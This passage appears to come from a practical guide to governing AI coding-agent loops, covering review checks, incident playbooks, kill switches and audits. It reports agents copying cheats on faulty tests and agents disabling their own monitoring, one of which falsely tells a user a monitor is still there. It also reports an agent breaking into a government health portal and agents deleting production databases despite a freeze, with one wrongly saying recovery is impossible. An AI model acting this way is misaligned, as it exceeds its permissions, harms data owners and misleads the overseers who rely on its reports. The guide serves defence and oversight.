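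The timing of warnings from honest agents made a large difference. After a warning, 20 percent of agents still cheated when the record had no label on the cheat, compared with 82 percent when the record showed it as accepted. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96 to 68 percent.

Most of these experiments planted the first cheat and used a single OpenAI model, and all of them involved a faulty test. Results varied greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Cheating was also less common without the original conversation. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated on a second problem. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the figure was 39 percent, close to the 32 percent among agents whose first problem had shown no cheat.

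Cheating could spread through the firm's loops because agents read earlier branches and notes from previous runs. Vaid proposes marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and warning other agents before the system accepts anything. The firm does both and starts each run with a fresh agent. It also moves rejected branches where agents can't read them. This last step is only a reasonable guess, because Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats stops the spread.

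### Signs that review is failing

| Sign | How to look for it | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Very fast approvals | Measure the time between one reviewer's consecutive approvals | The reviewer approved a change again after a routine update |
| No refusals | Count refusals for each reviewer and loop | The loop does an easy job well |
| Approvals based on the summary alone | Plant a change whose summary leaves out one edit | The edit is easy to overlook even in the code |
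| More approvals and fewer comments | Compare each reviewer's first and latest 50 reviews | The agent has improved |
| Conditions written into an approval | Search approvals for unfinished requests | Someone met the condition before the merge |
| Approvals that an agent submitted | Compare approvals with the agents' session logs | The agent relayed a person's decision |

Bashi AI's records contain several of these signs. One engineer approved two pull requests on a condition, but GitHub treated both as ordinary approvals, so they merged before anyone had met it. Reviewers requested changes on 2.7 percent of pull requests before the stricter rule began and 5.2 percent after. Manji notes that these figures show some reviewers objected, but not how closely anyone read the pull requests.

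A long run of approvals needs similarly careful interpretation. If one change in ten deserved refusal, a reviewer who caught every bad one would approve 50 in a row about 0.5 percent of the time. If one in 100 did, this would happen about 60 percent of the time. After a long run, the firm has a second engineer reread some of the changes, but it doesn't assume that the first reviewer was careless.

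These checks are mostly proposals. Kang suggests tracking how long reviews take and how often reviewers modify the work, and Osmani recommends tracking review time for each accepted change. Yu and colleagues propose rotating reviewers and auditing long runs of approvals. Rotation could spread the load, but it has a drawback at the firm, where reviewers must know the code they approve.

Planting faults is a more direct way to measure reviewers' performance. The firm tells its reviewers that some pull requests will contain deliberate errors, and a separate check prevents those from merging. It plants 20 errors over three months. If the team catches 16, its estimated detection rate is 80 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 58 to 92 percent. This estimate is too imprecise to rank individuals, so the firm uses it only for the team. If the team catches fewer than half, the firm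 cuts the loops' daily quotas before asking reviewers to concentrate harder.

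## Responding when a loop goes wrong

A review team that catches 80 percent of planted errors still misses one in five, and some of what a loop does never reaches a reviewer. The invented firm keeps its incident playbook to one page, because the person reading it may have just woken up:

1. Anyone who suspects harm pages the on-call engineer, who sets a severity level.
2. The on-call engineer is the incident lead until another named person takes over, and notes the time of each decision.
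3. The lead stops the loop or narrows its permissions.
4. The lead revokes the loop's credentials and any others it could have read.
5. A second engineer looks for agents, jobs and schedules that the loop started.
6. The second engineer copies the logs, instructions and working files before anyone repairs anything.
7. The engineer responsible for each affected system undoes the damage.
8. The head of engineering notifies the people and organisations affected.
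9. An engineer other than the loop's owner finds the cause.
10. The platform lead or the head of engineering decides whether the loop may restart.

The steps overlap, and the eighth should begin long before the seventh is complete. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a similar sequence for critical safety incidents, with detection and triage first, then investigation and mitigation, then external reporting. That framework is a published commitment, while the firm's version, with its roles and time limits, is only an example of how a small company might adapt the idea.

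### Severity levels

| Level | Trigger | Response time | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Wasted spending within the loop's limits, or a faulty change that nobody has merged | Next working day | The owner or deputy may pause the loop |
| Moderate | Spending beyond a limit, or faulty code in the main branch | One hour | The on-call engineer may pause any loop and hold releases |
| Serious | Harm to a live service, deleted data that the firm can restore, or a loop that weakens its own checks | 15 minutes | The on-call engineer may stop every loop and restore earlier versions |
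| Critical | A leaked secret, exposed personal data, data loss without a tested backup, or unauthorised access to an outside system | 15 minutes to answer, then 30 to revoke every exposed credential | The on-call engineer may also revoke any credential and take services offline; the head of engineering handles outside notices |

The on-call engineer chooses the severity level based on what the loop could have reached, because nobody will know the actual damage for hours. The lead can lower the level later. Nobody needs permission to stop a loop at the serious and critical levels, and the firm doesn't criticise anyone for a stop that proves unnecessary.

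Unauthorised access to someone else's system is always critical, however small the effect. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct implications minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). A severity scale based only on measured damage would have ranked the breach near the bottom.

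### Alarms that a loop can switch off

A loop may be able to disable the alerts that should report it. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two such cases. On October 3, an agent working on a repair turned off automatic alerts to OpenAI's security team. It treated an earlier instruction not to send messages while searching Slack history as a reason to suppress the alerts. On October 6, OpenAI discovered that another agent, while migrating a program, had removed the program's monitoring to match a reference version. The agent then falsely told the user that the monitor was still there.

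Both agents had considered whether to preserve the safeguards, but took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them. OpenAI is trying to make monitoring harder to disable and is developing tests for whether agents tend to evade it. The company suggests that the behaviour may be "benign" over-persistence, but says it has no "satisfying explanation" yet.

The firm runs its monitors under accounts that no loop can use and keeps their settings outside the repositories that loops can edit. Each monitor also sends a signal every five minutes. If two signals in a row fail to arrive, as happens when a monitor is turned off, the system pages the on-call engineer.

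A responder can ask an agent what it did, since the answer may suggest where to look. But the answer may be false, as the denial was, so the responder should then check the change history and the receiving system's logs. The firm treats any weakening of monitoring as serious even if no other problem is found, because it may have hidden something worse.

### What keeps running after a kill switch

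A kill switch often fails to stop everything a loop has started. The scheduler starts a parent process, which may start several agents, and those agents may start test commands or sessions on other machines. On Linux, ending a parent process doesn't necessarily end its children. The operating system can assign them a new parent, and they keep running. Shutting down the container or virtual machine stops everything inside it, but not a cloud session that an agent opened elsewhere.

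Work that the loop has already queued can also go ahead after the loop stops. The loop may have pushed a commit that starts a build, scheduled a job for later, or opened a pull request that GitHub will merge automatically once its tests pass.

Credentials can cause trouble for the longest time, because services accept a valid key even after the loop using it has stopped. Anyone who has copied the key can use it from anywhere. Revoking the key may not be enough, because some services exchange keys for temporary tokens, which can remain valid until they expire. The lead therefore has to revoke the key and end any active sessions it created.

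To stop a loop, the lead disables its trigger, cuts off its machine's network access, cancels its queued jobs and then revokes its credentials. If the loop is actively doing damage, the lead revokes the credentials first, since that can be faster than finding every process. The second engineer then searches the model bills, GitHub's audit log and the list of scheduled jobs for the loop's identifier. An agent that used another account won't appear under that identifier, so the engineer also checks for new keys, new schedules and unfamiliar connections from the same period.

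The lead confirms that the stop worked by trying one of the old keys, which should be rejected. The second engineer watches for another ten minutes to make sure no new calls appear.

Even a perfect kill switch may come too late to prevent damage. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which supplies software to car rental companies. According to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, one command removed the database and its volume-level backups in nine seconds. An engineer with a 15-minute response time could not have prevented any of the deletion. A kill switch can limit harm that continues or repeats, but a company has to guard against a single destructive command beforehand, by limiting permissions and delaying deletions.

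### When to narrow permissions instead

Stopping a loop immediately can make some incidents worse. Suppose one of the firm's loops is converting customer records to a new format in batches of 1,000, and an engineer notices that it deletes the originals too early. Killing the loop partway through a batch could leave records that neither the old nor the new software can read. Instead, the lead removes the loop's permission to delete records or start another batch, lets the current batch finish and then pauses the loop.

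Narrowing what a loop may do also makes sense when only part of it is faulty. If a loop that reports security updates starts opening bad pull requests, the lead can withdraw its write access and keep the reports. For most loops, though, an interrupted run leaves an untidy branch at worst.

The lead narrows a loop's permissions only if three conditions hold: the firm knows what the loop can reach, the receiving system will enforce the change immediately, and someone will watch the loop until it finishes. A loop that has tampered with its monitoring doesn't meet the third condition, because nobody can rely on what the monitoring shows. If a secret has leaked, the lead revokes it at once, even if that interrupts useful work.

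### Preserving evidence and recovering data

Responders should copy the evidence before they repair anything. The firm saves the run log, the agent's instructions, its working copy, the tool calls and the list of permissions in force, and stores them where no loop can write. The registry's stop method for the dependency loop originally ended with shutting down the sandbox, which would have erased its memory. The engineer now cuts off the network and saves a snapshot before shutting it down.

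Data may be recoverable even when the agent says it isn't. In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing Replit's coding agent. The agent deleted a live database despite a freeze on changes, removing data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). It told Lemkin that restoring the earlier version wouldn't work, but he tried anyway and recovered the data.

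The consequences were milder than some headlines suggested. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, the data was real but belonged to a demonstration app, though Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work. At the time, Replit used the same database for previews, tests and production.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better recovery tools, and a mode in which the agent can only plan. Masad also promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation into the cause, according to NDTV. Replit now says that its agent can't modify the production database. But publishing an app also applies the agent's structural changes in development to production, including deleted tables and columns, so the user still has to check them first.

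In the PocketOS case, an AI coding agent doing a routine task in staging used a root API token, which gave it very broad powers over the company's hosting account, and deleted the production database and backups. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports a 30-hour outage. According to Tom's Hardware, Railway, the cloud provider, restored the files and extended its 48-hour delay on deletions to cover more cases. Railway was also still working on narrower permissions for agents' tokens.

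Both companies changed the system around the agent rather than relying on better instructions. Railway's delay is especially useful because it works even if an agent ignores an instruction or misunderstands its task. A company can get similar protection by keeping at least one backup in an account that no coding agent can reach.

The repair depends on the kind of harm.

| Harm | Repair | What may remain |
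|---|---|---|
| Wasted spending | Pause the loop and fix the fault that made it repeat | The cost, unless the vendor gives a refund |
| Faulty merged code | Hold releases and restore the previous version | Anything the code did while it was live |
| Data loss | Stop writing to the affected storage, contact the provider and restore a copy | Changes made since the last good copy |
| Leaked secret | Revoke it, issue a new one and search for uses of the old one | Data that someone has already copied |
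| Access to an outside system | Cut off the loop and contact the system's owner | Files or changes that only the owner should remove |

The step in the last row is easy to get wrong. The agent in the Medicare incident created a small test file on the government's server. An engineer who went back in to delete it would have made a second unauthorised entry and might have destroyed evidence the owner needed.

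### Telling the people affected

OpenAI's main mistake in responding to the Medicare incident was waiting too long to report it. The company had asked an experimental internal model to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. Gibson (2026) reports in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* that, according to the company, the model had difficulty finding the information and took unauthorised actions. A coding loop with internet access could create the same duty to report, although this was not a coding task.

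Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delays from documents that the government released in November:

| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the Medicare portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address for public security tips | 83 |
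| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |

OpenAI took almost eight weeks to find the breach, and found it only because it reviewed old activity after its models broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July. Finding one breach among what the company described as billions of runs may well be difficult, but the 29 days it then took to share its findings are harder to excuse. OpenAI wanted to finish its investigation and then give a detailed account, but later accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

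The first notice was inaccurate despite the delay. The September email reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but OpenAI's public statement later that month listed credentials among the items the model had retrieved. A short, early message that separated known facts from open questions would have given the agency more time and left OpenAI less to correct.

The delay continued after OpenAI sent the email. The agency checked that inbox once a day, and the Prime Minister's office and other central bodies didn't learn of the incident until nine days after the email. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* called the timeliness and method of OpenAI's initial disclosure "inadequate". It also found that the government's own procedures suited malicious attacks but not new kinds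 of incident like this one. The review recommends that Australia consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents within a fixed time, and the government plans penalties for AI companies that don't report cybersecurity incidents quickly.

OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Twelve days earlier, it had published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which sets out a process for investigating and disclosing cases where OpenAI's models behave in unexpected or concerning ways. The framework is voluntary, so it doesn't replace a legal duty to notify.

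The firm has 24 hours to contact the owner of any outside system that a loop has entered. The head of engineering calls a named security contact, if there is one, and keeps trying until a person confirms receipt. The message includes the times, the systems, the kind of access, a phone number and what the firm doesn't yet know. The firm also forwards messages sent to its public security address to the on-call engineer's pager, in case an outsider notices a problem first.

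### Legal deadlines

The best-known deadline is in Article 33 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. An organisation that decides how and why to process personal data has to report a breach to its supervisory authority without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. It doesn't have to report a breach that is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. If the risk is high, it generally has to tell the people affected too. A company that only processes data for a customer has to notify that customer without undue delay.

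A breach can be an accidental loss as well as a theft, so an agent that deletes personal data may start the reporting deadline. Article 33 allows an organisation to supply information in stages, so the first report doesn't have to be complete. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring reports to the authority only for high-risk breaches. A company should therefore have a lawyer confirm, before any incident, which rules apply.

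Another EU deadline, in the code of practice for general-purpose AI that OpenAI has signed, gives model providers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after becoming aware of it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. A company that only uses a coding agent isn't a provider in that sense, but it may still have duties under other national laws, industry rules and contracts, some with shorter deadlines. The firm keeps a list of these duties and who signs each notice.

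### A timed exercise

The firm tests the playbook on a copy of its nightly dependency loop. The real loop can now only report updates, so the platform team restores the copy's permission to merge them and runs it in a separate repository with its own build servers and dummy keys. The harmful package is also a dummy, and sends any keys it finds to a server the firm controls. The on-call engineer knows that an exercise will happen that month, but not when.

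| Time on Saturday | Event |
|---|---|
| 02:00 | The loop merges the package. A build server installs it, and the package copies the server's keys |
| 02:05 | A test fails, so the test-repair loop starts. It installs the package and loses its own key |
| 02:12 | An organiser uses a decoy key, which has no legitimate purpose, and an alarm pages the on-call engineer |
| 02:19 | The engineer answers, declares a critical incident and calls the head of engineering |
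| 02:23 | The engineer disables the dependency loop, cuts off its machine and starts a snapshot |
| 02:30 | A build that was already in the queue starts on a second server and installs the package again |
| 02:34 | The engineer pauses every loop and empties the build queue |
| 02:41 | The engineer revokes all the keys listed in the registry for both loops |
| 03:20 | A security engineer finds and revokes a deployment key that the registry doesn't list |
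| 03:40 | A second engineer approves the return to the old package, and the team starts rebuilding both servers |
| 05:00 | The organisers supply a log in which someone used the deployment key at 02:55 to download 3,000 customers' email addresses |

The engineer answered within seven minutes, well inside the limit, and stopped the dependency loop four minutes later. By then the package was in the main branch, so stopping the loop did almost nothing to contain the damage. Every machine that installed the firm's software from that branch was exposed.

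The firm missed the 02:49 deadline for revoking credentials by 31 minutes. The organisers had set the theft for 02:55 so that a late response would have consequences. The engineer followed the registry correctly, but each entry lists only the keys the firm gave to that loop. The package ran on a build server and could read everything stored there.

The notification step was slow because the head of engineering spent four hours finding out which authority to contact and who could sign the report. The GDPR reporting period began at 05:00, when the firm learned that personal data was involved, and would end at 05:00 on Tuesday, because weekends count. The mock report went out at 13:00, with 64 hours left, but the margin would have been smaller if the firm had found the log before a holiday.

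The firm removes the deployment key from the build servers and issues short-lived keys when someone approves a release. It writes one command that pauses every loop, empties the build queue and blocks the affected package. It adds the authority's contact details to the playbook. The team will repeat the exercise in three months, with a different person on call.

The exercise shows little about how well the firm would detect a real attack. An attacker might have left the decoy key alone or written a package that stayed inactive for a week, and then nobody would have paged the engineer at 02:12. The firm will therefore start some exercises with a vaguer clue, such as an unfamiliar network connection or an email from a customer.

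### Finding the cause

The investigator asks why the loop was able to do the damage, why its verifier accepted the result and why the alarm didn't come sooner. In the exercise, the loop could merge unreviewed code, its tests checked whether the software worked but not what the package did during installation, and only the use of a stolen key raised an alarm. A finding that the model made a mistake is rarely useful, because the firm can't prevent every mistake.

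The investigator also looks for earlier cases by searching at least the previous 90 days of runs for the same command, package or destination. The search includes other loops that share the faulty permission or verifier. After the Hugging Face break-in, for example, OpenAI's review found activity affecting four Australian agencies. In one case, agents found an exposed access key and used it to query a health reporting system in Victoria. In another, they tried and failed to bypass access controls.

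Sometimes the cause remains unclear, as with OpenAI's agents that weakened their monitoring. If the firm can remove the permission that made the harm possible, doing so is usually better than keeping the loop off indefinitely, because the loop can do its remaining work while the investigation continues. OpenAI responded to the Medicare incident partly in this way, adding network restrictions, more monitoring and controls to block live internet access.

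### Restart and demotion

After a moderate, serious or critical incident, a loop may restart only when:

1. Someone has revoked every credential the loop could have exposed and confirmed that the old ones no longer work.
2. The second engineer has accounted for all the agents and jobs it started.
3. The firm has repaired the damage, or the head of engineering has accepted in writing what it can't repair.
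4. A test in an isolated copy repeats the events that led to the harm and shows that a new control stops them.
5. The platform lead approves the restart after a moderate incident, or the head of engineering after a serious or critical one. If the approver owns the loop, the other takes the decision.

The fourth condition matters most. If the only change is a new line in the agent's instructions, testers should assume that the agent will ignore it. The Replit agent deleted data despite explicit instructions not to proceed without approval.

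A loop that caused a moderate incident restarts one tier lower. After a serious or critical incident, it returns as report-only, whatever its previous tier. Its record of checked decisions resets to zero. Report-only is the lowest tier, so a report-only loop that causes an incident stays off until the firm has removed the access it misused.

Owners may not report problems if they expect their loop to be demoted. The firm therefore doesn't demote a loop for a minor incident, or for a near miss that its owner reports. The owner still has to fix the fault, and the platform team checks whether other loops share it.

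In the exercise, the dependency loop moves from unattended to report-only, the tier the real loop already has. The test-repair loop ran the harmful package three times before its circuit breaker paused it, but it keeps its tier because it did its job correctly and installed only what was in the main branch. It gets a new key and a clean machine.

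## Checking that the policy is followed and worth its cost

The exercise exposed a deployment key that was missing from the registry, although everyone had followed the rules for writing entries. Gaps like this stay hidden until someone looks for them, so a company has to decide who is responsible for looking.

### Who owns the policy

A company can't leave enforcement to its AI suppliers. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026) found that suppliers' terms restrict use but leave enforcement entirely to users and organisations.

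The advisory firm IBRS recommends a committee that owns the policy, the list of approved tools and the automated controls. IBRS's *AI Coding Governance is an Architecture Problem, Not a Policy Problem* says the committee needs members with technical knowledge, quarterly reviews and the authority to withdraw a tool's approval. AWS recommends dividing the work between a central council and a lead in each business unit. The council would set identity standards and control the company-wide kill switch, while each lead would limit agents' permissions, justify their costs and respond first to local incidents. Neither recommendation comes with evidence of results.

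At the invented firm, the head of engineering owns the policy, because disputes between speed, cost and risk end up there anyway.

| Group | What it decides | What it does | What it may not do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform team | How to enforce each rule | Runs the registry, scheduler and gates | Audit its own controls |
| Security | Which data and credentials loops may reach | Investigates leaks and approves exceptions on access | Take over ownership of a team's loop |
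| Finance | The size of the monthly pool, with the head of engineering | Compares suppliers' bills with the registry | Choose which loops run |
| Engineering teams | Which loops they need | Own their loops and review the changes | Approve exceptions for their own loops |

Finance compares the bills because the platform team issues the model keys and would otherwise be checking its own work.

### Turning a written rule into an automatic check

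The easiest way to give agents a rule is to add it to the instruction file they load at the start of each session, often called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) cites a study of 2,303 of these files in which only 14.5 percent specified security or governance constraints.

Agents often ignore the rules in their instruction files. Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, added a rule to the instruction files for 86 programming tasks, telling agents to put a particular comment in every Python function they added or changed. The best result was from Claude Opus 5, which complied in 78 percent of sessions when the rule was a direct instruction and 64 percent when it began with "if". Claude Sonnet 5 ranged from 72 percent for the direct instruction to 17 percent for a version beginning with "never". Two open-weight models stayed below 21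 percent whatever the wording. The experiment used one harmless rule and one sentence for each style of wording, so results may differ for other rules.

Agents comply less when they have to find the rules themselves. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, gave four agents tasks from 49 open-source projects that had rules for AI contributions. The agents opened the relevant policy in only 12 of 347 runs, leaving aside rules in files that load automatically. In *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026), agents searched for policies in 28.9 percent of runs even when explicitly told to. Supplying the policies in advance raised compliance by only 8.75 percent on average.

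Giving agents feedback on finished work does much better for some rules. When Yang and colleagues told agents which rule they had broken and asked for a correction, 90 to 100 percent of those that had skipped required tests then ran them. But no unaided agent declined to contribute to a project that bans AI contributions, or handed over a step reserved for a person. When the instruction file quoted the ban, only GPT-5.5 refused, in 3 of 30 runs, and with feedback no agent refused more than 23 percent of the time. Feedback can therefore get agents to add a missing step, but rules that require them to hold back need outside enforcement.

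One of the firm's rules is of that kind: a loop may change only the files listed in its registry entry. The platform team turns it into a check that runs on every pull request from a loop:

1. The script reads the loop's identifier and looks up its permitted files in the main branch's copy of the registry. If it used the copy in the pull request, a loop could add files to its own list.
2. It compares every changed file with that list. For a renamed file, it checks both the old and new names.
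3. If a file isn't on the list, the script blocks the merge and sends the loop one message naming the file and the rule.
4. If the corrected version also fails, the scheduler pauses the loop and alerts its owner.
5. If the script can't read the registry, it blocks the merge.

For the first two weeks, the check only issues warnings. Six of the nine warnings involve files that the test suite rewrites automatically, so the team adds those files to the list before the check starts blocking merges. The rule also stays in the loop's instructions, stated directly, because a loop that follows it the first time doesn't need another run.

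Reviewers still have to judge whether a change to a permitted file serves the loop's purpose, because the check can't detect that. IBRS recommends automating other basic checks, including searches for secrets in every AI-assisted pull request. It also suggests flagging changes with an unusually high proportion of AI-written code and no matching tests.

### Exceptions that end on their own

Suppose the payments team is converting its settings files to a new format and wants the test-repair loop to edit them for two weeks. The loop's owner requests an exception by opening a pull request against the registry. The request states the rule to be waived, the loop, the extra files, the reason, any added safeguard and the end date.

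The platform lead approves exceptions to the rules on files, and a security engineer approves exceptions to the rules on access. An agent may draft a request for an exception but may not approve one. *When Agent Governance Helps* (Johnson and Naimi, 2026) also lists security exceptions among nine kinds of decision that organisations should not delegate to agents.

The automatic check reads the list of exceptions each time it runs, so it blocks changes to the payment settings again once the exception's end date passes. An exception lasts at most 30 days, and its approver can renew it once. After that, the head of engineering has to refuse another renewal or change the rule, since a rule that needs constant exceptions is probably wrong. No exception can waive a required human approval or let a loop edit its own controls. Requests for money follow the separate procedure for the shared pool.

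### A quarterly audit

The firm's audit takes two days each quarter. An engineer from outside the platform team leads it, with help from finance. The schedule and figures are invented, but the four parts would suit most companies.

Finance checks the suppliers' bills against the registry, and the auditor checks GitHub's logs against it, using the firm's existing methods for finding unregistered loops. They also check the registry against the bills and logs, because an active entry without charges suggests that the loop has stopped running or is being billed elsewhere.

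The auditor also checks how many runs the monitors miss. If the scheduler started 9,000 runs in a month and the monitors recorded 8,730, they missed 3 percent. Large AI companies have this problem too. In October, the evaluator METR found gaps in the coverage of OpenAI's internal agent monitoring (Rein and Kaufman, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, 2026). OpenAI says it then extended the coverage (*How we detect frontier model misalignment*, 2026).

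To test whether the check blocks forbidden changes, the auditor works in a copy of the repository and uses a loop's account to change a file outside the loop's permitted list. The auditor then tries to get around the check by renaming the file, editing the registry in the same pull request and citing an expired exception. The platform team doesn't know which attempts to expect, so it can't prepare for them specifically.

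At 36 pull requests a day, the firm approves up to about 2,270 a quarter. Software can check whether each one had an independent approver. The auditor reads a random sample of 60 to judge what software can't, such as whether the evidence supported the change and whether the reviewer's own check was relevant. If all 60 pass, the 95 percent upper bound on the share of bad approvals is about 5 percent. This is enough to rule out widespread rubber-stamping, but a few careless approvals a week could still go undetected.

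**Rehearse the playbook.** The auditor chooses a new scenario and includes one fault from the previous exercise, to see whether the repair worked.

### Five measures and how people could game them

| Measure | Formula | How someone could game it | A partial remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered share of agent spending | Spending by registered loops ÷ spending by all loops | Run a loop under a personal subscription or as an engineer's session | Include expense claims and sessions that run overnight |
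| Cost per accepted change | (Model use + review time + rework) ÷ changes still in place after 30 days | Split one repair into several | Count problems solved |
| Defects that escape review | Defects found after merging ÷ all defects found | Report fewer bugs, or pad the total with trivial faults caught in review | Count only serious faults, and compare the result with the planted errors |
| Time to stop a loop | Time its last credential stops working − time of the first alarm | Stop the clock when someone presses the switch | Take both times from system logs |
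| Age of open exceptions | Today's date − date of first approval, as a median and a maximum | Close an exception and open an identical one | Keep the original date for the same loop and rule |

The choice of endpoint can greatly change the measured response time. In the firm's exercise, the engineer disabled the dependency loop 11 minutes after the alarm, but the team took 68 minutes to revoke the last stolen key, so reporting an 11-minute response would have been accurate but badly misleading.

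Cost per accepted change is the measure most likely to alter a decision. The test-repair loop spends $2,095 a month on model use and proposes 210 repairs, of which engineers accept 160. At 20 minutes each and $100 an hour, reviewing all 210 costs another $7,000. If every accepted repair lasts and none needs rework, the cost per repair is

($2,095 + $7,000) ÷ 160 = about $57

Model use alone came to about $13 per repair. If an engineer would need 45 minutes to make a typical repair by hand, at a cost of $75, the loop saves the firm about $2,900 a month. If the engineer would need only 30 minutes, the loop loses about $1,100.

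The same figures help show whether the review rule is worth its cost. Reviewers reject 50 repairs a month, so each rejection costs the firm $140. Review pays for itself if a bad repair in the main branch would take, on average, more than 84 minutes of engineering time to find and undo. Some rejections are a matter of taste, which raises the break-even point, but a single repair that overcharged customers could cost more than a year of reviews.

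The firm sets no targets for the five measures and ties no one's bonus to them, because a target would give people a reason to use the tricks in the table.

### Whether governance helps

Johnson and Naimi tested whether a written procedure improves agents' work. They wrote about 5,200 characters of instructions on matters such as pursuing goals, respecting limits and leaving certain decisions to people, then ran agents on the same 75 tasks with and without the instructions. The tasks simulated American healthcare administration, with 25 each in prior authorisation (requesting an insurer's approval for treatment), utilisation management (the insurer's review of such requests) and care management. An agent passed a task only if its work met every required check.

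| Model | Type of task | Passed without the procedure | Passed with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Prior authorisation | 24% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Utilisation management | 8% | 16% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Prior authorisation | 12% | 32% |
| Kimi 2.7-code | Prior authorisation | 12% | 32% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | Prior authorisation | 28% | 28% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | Care management | 25% | 8% |
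| Claude Fable 5 | Prior authorisation | 20% | 16% |

The procedure helped Gemini with one kind of work but lowered its average score on utilisation management by 0.248 on a scale from 0 to 1. Several of these differences could be due to chance, because each agent attempted each task only once and each row covers only about 25 tasks.

A one-sentence instruction worked better than the full procedure for a smaller model, Qwen3.6. Out of 20 tasks, the model passed two with neither, one with the full procedure, and four when told to reread everything it wrote to confirm that it had been saved. The difference between two and four is well within chance. Johnson and Naimi suspect that long instructions use up limited capacity that a model needs for the task. A shortened procedure did less harm than the full one, which fits that explanation but doesn't prove it.

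The largest gain came from telling Opus 4.8 what a finished piece of work should contain in each case. With this guidance, it passed 68 percent of prior authorisation tasks on a single attempt. A headline figure of 84 percent comes from selecting among five attempts. When the researchers removed the case-specific facts but kept the general guidance, the model passed 48 percent, still twice its unaided rate. They froze the guidance before these final runs, but they had refined it by studying failures on the same 25 tasks, so new tasks would be a fairer test.

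The procedure had required agents to bring every case to its correct final status, and some continued when they should have stopped. Giving them permission to override a tool's recommendation made no difference. But one task went from a total failure to a full pass when the instruction was rewritten to count refusing, escalating and asking for more information as complete outcomes. The firm now lists "hand this to a person" as a successful way for a run to end. That may help with the handoffs that Yang and colleagues' agents never made unaided, though one task is very weak evidence.

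The study provides little evidence about most of the firm's policy because it tested only instructions and measured task success, not harm prevented. Of the 26 components in Johnson and Naimi's framework, the main procedure used eight fully and four partly. It left out approval gates, enforced permissions and audit records. The results are a good reason to keep instruction files short and specific, but they can't show whether registries, spending limits or human review work.

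Published descriptions of agents give companies little help with those controls. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 public documents, of which 46 were research papers and 17 were other sources such as technical guides and governance frameworks. Forty clearly described the tools through which an agent acts, and 37 described its logs or other monitoring. Only seven clearly explained when an agent passes a problem to someone else, six described a checkpoint before a consequential action, and four described an independent verifier. Two described how to recover from a bad action, and one described a way for affected people to challenge it.

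Many of the other documents mentioned these controls without enough detail to copy. One person did the main coding of the documents, and the sample was chosen for its detail. Companies may also have controls they don't publish. The counts therefore show what outsiders can learn about the controls rather than how common they are.

Shi and DiFranzo use code repositories to show why logs aren't enough. A repository can preserve every edit and test result, but a review before merging comes too late if a test has already called an outside service or a command has exposed a secret. They propose following a single action through permission, execution, logging, checkpoint, validation, recovery and challenge. The firm adds this exercise to its audit, applying it to one randomly chosen change. On the first attempt, it finds that colleagues have no set way to object when a loop changes their files,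 so it requires loop owners to answer objections within two working days.

### How strict the rules should be

Heavy rules slow people down and can lead them to work where the organisation can't see it. AWS blames slow central approval for unsanctioned agents, and IBRS warns that applying the same review to everything causes fatigue and workarounds.

But IBRS also describes a company whose rules are too light. It emails its developers a short policy, AI use spreads, and within months an audit finds proprietary code in public AI models, unreviewed code in production and agents with permissions nobody approved. With no named owner or enforced check, nobody is accountable for the result. IBRS argues that companies with minimal governance are no faster overall, because maintenance and security problems slow them down later. IBRS publishes no figures to support this claim, and it sells advice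 on the subject.

Open-source projects have faced the same choice. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026), a study of 281 projects' policies, cites earlier work that found such policies mainly regulate AI-assisted development instead of prohibiting it. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that agents will ignore a ban unless something blocks their contributions. *Regulating the Machine Contributor* (2026) compared open-source policies with the EU's AI Act and with American and international standards. It found that neither the policies nor the official frameworks address maintainers' workload, which is the burden most likely to make people abandon a strict rule.

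The two sides are partly arguing about different kinds of strictness. A very strict automatic check can take only seconds, while a mild rule that needs a manager's signature can delay work for days. Companies should therefore strictly limit what a loop can reach but require few people to approve it. For example, the firm blocks every change outside a loop's permitted files but registers report-only loops without waiting for anyone's approval.

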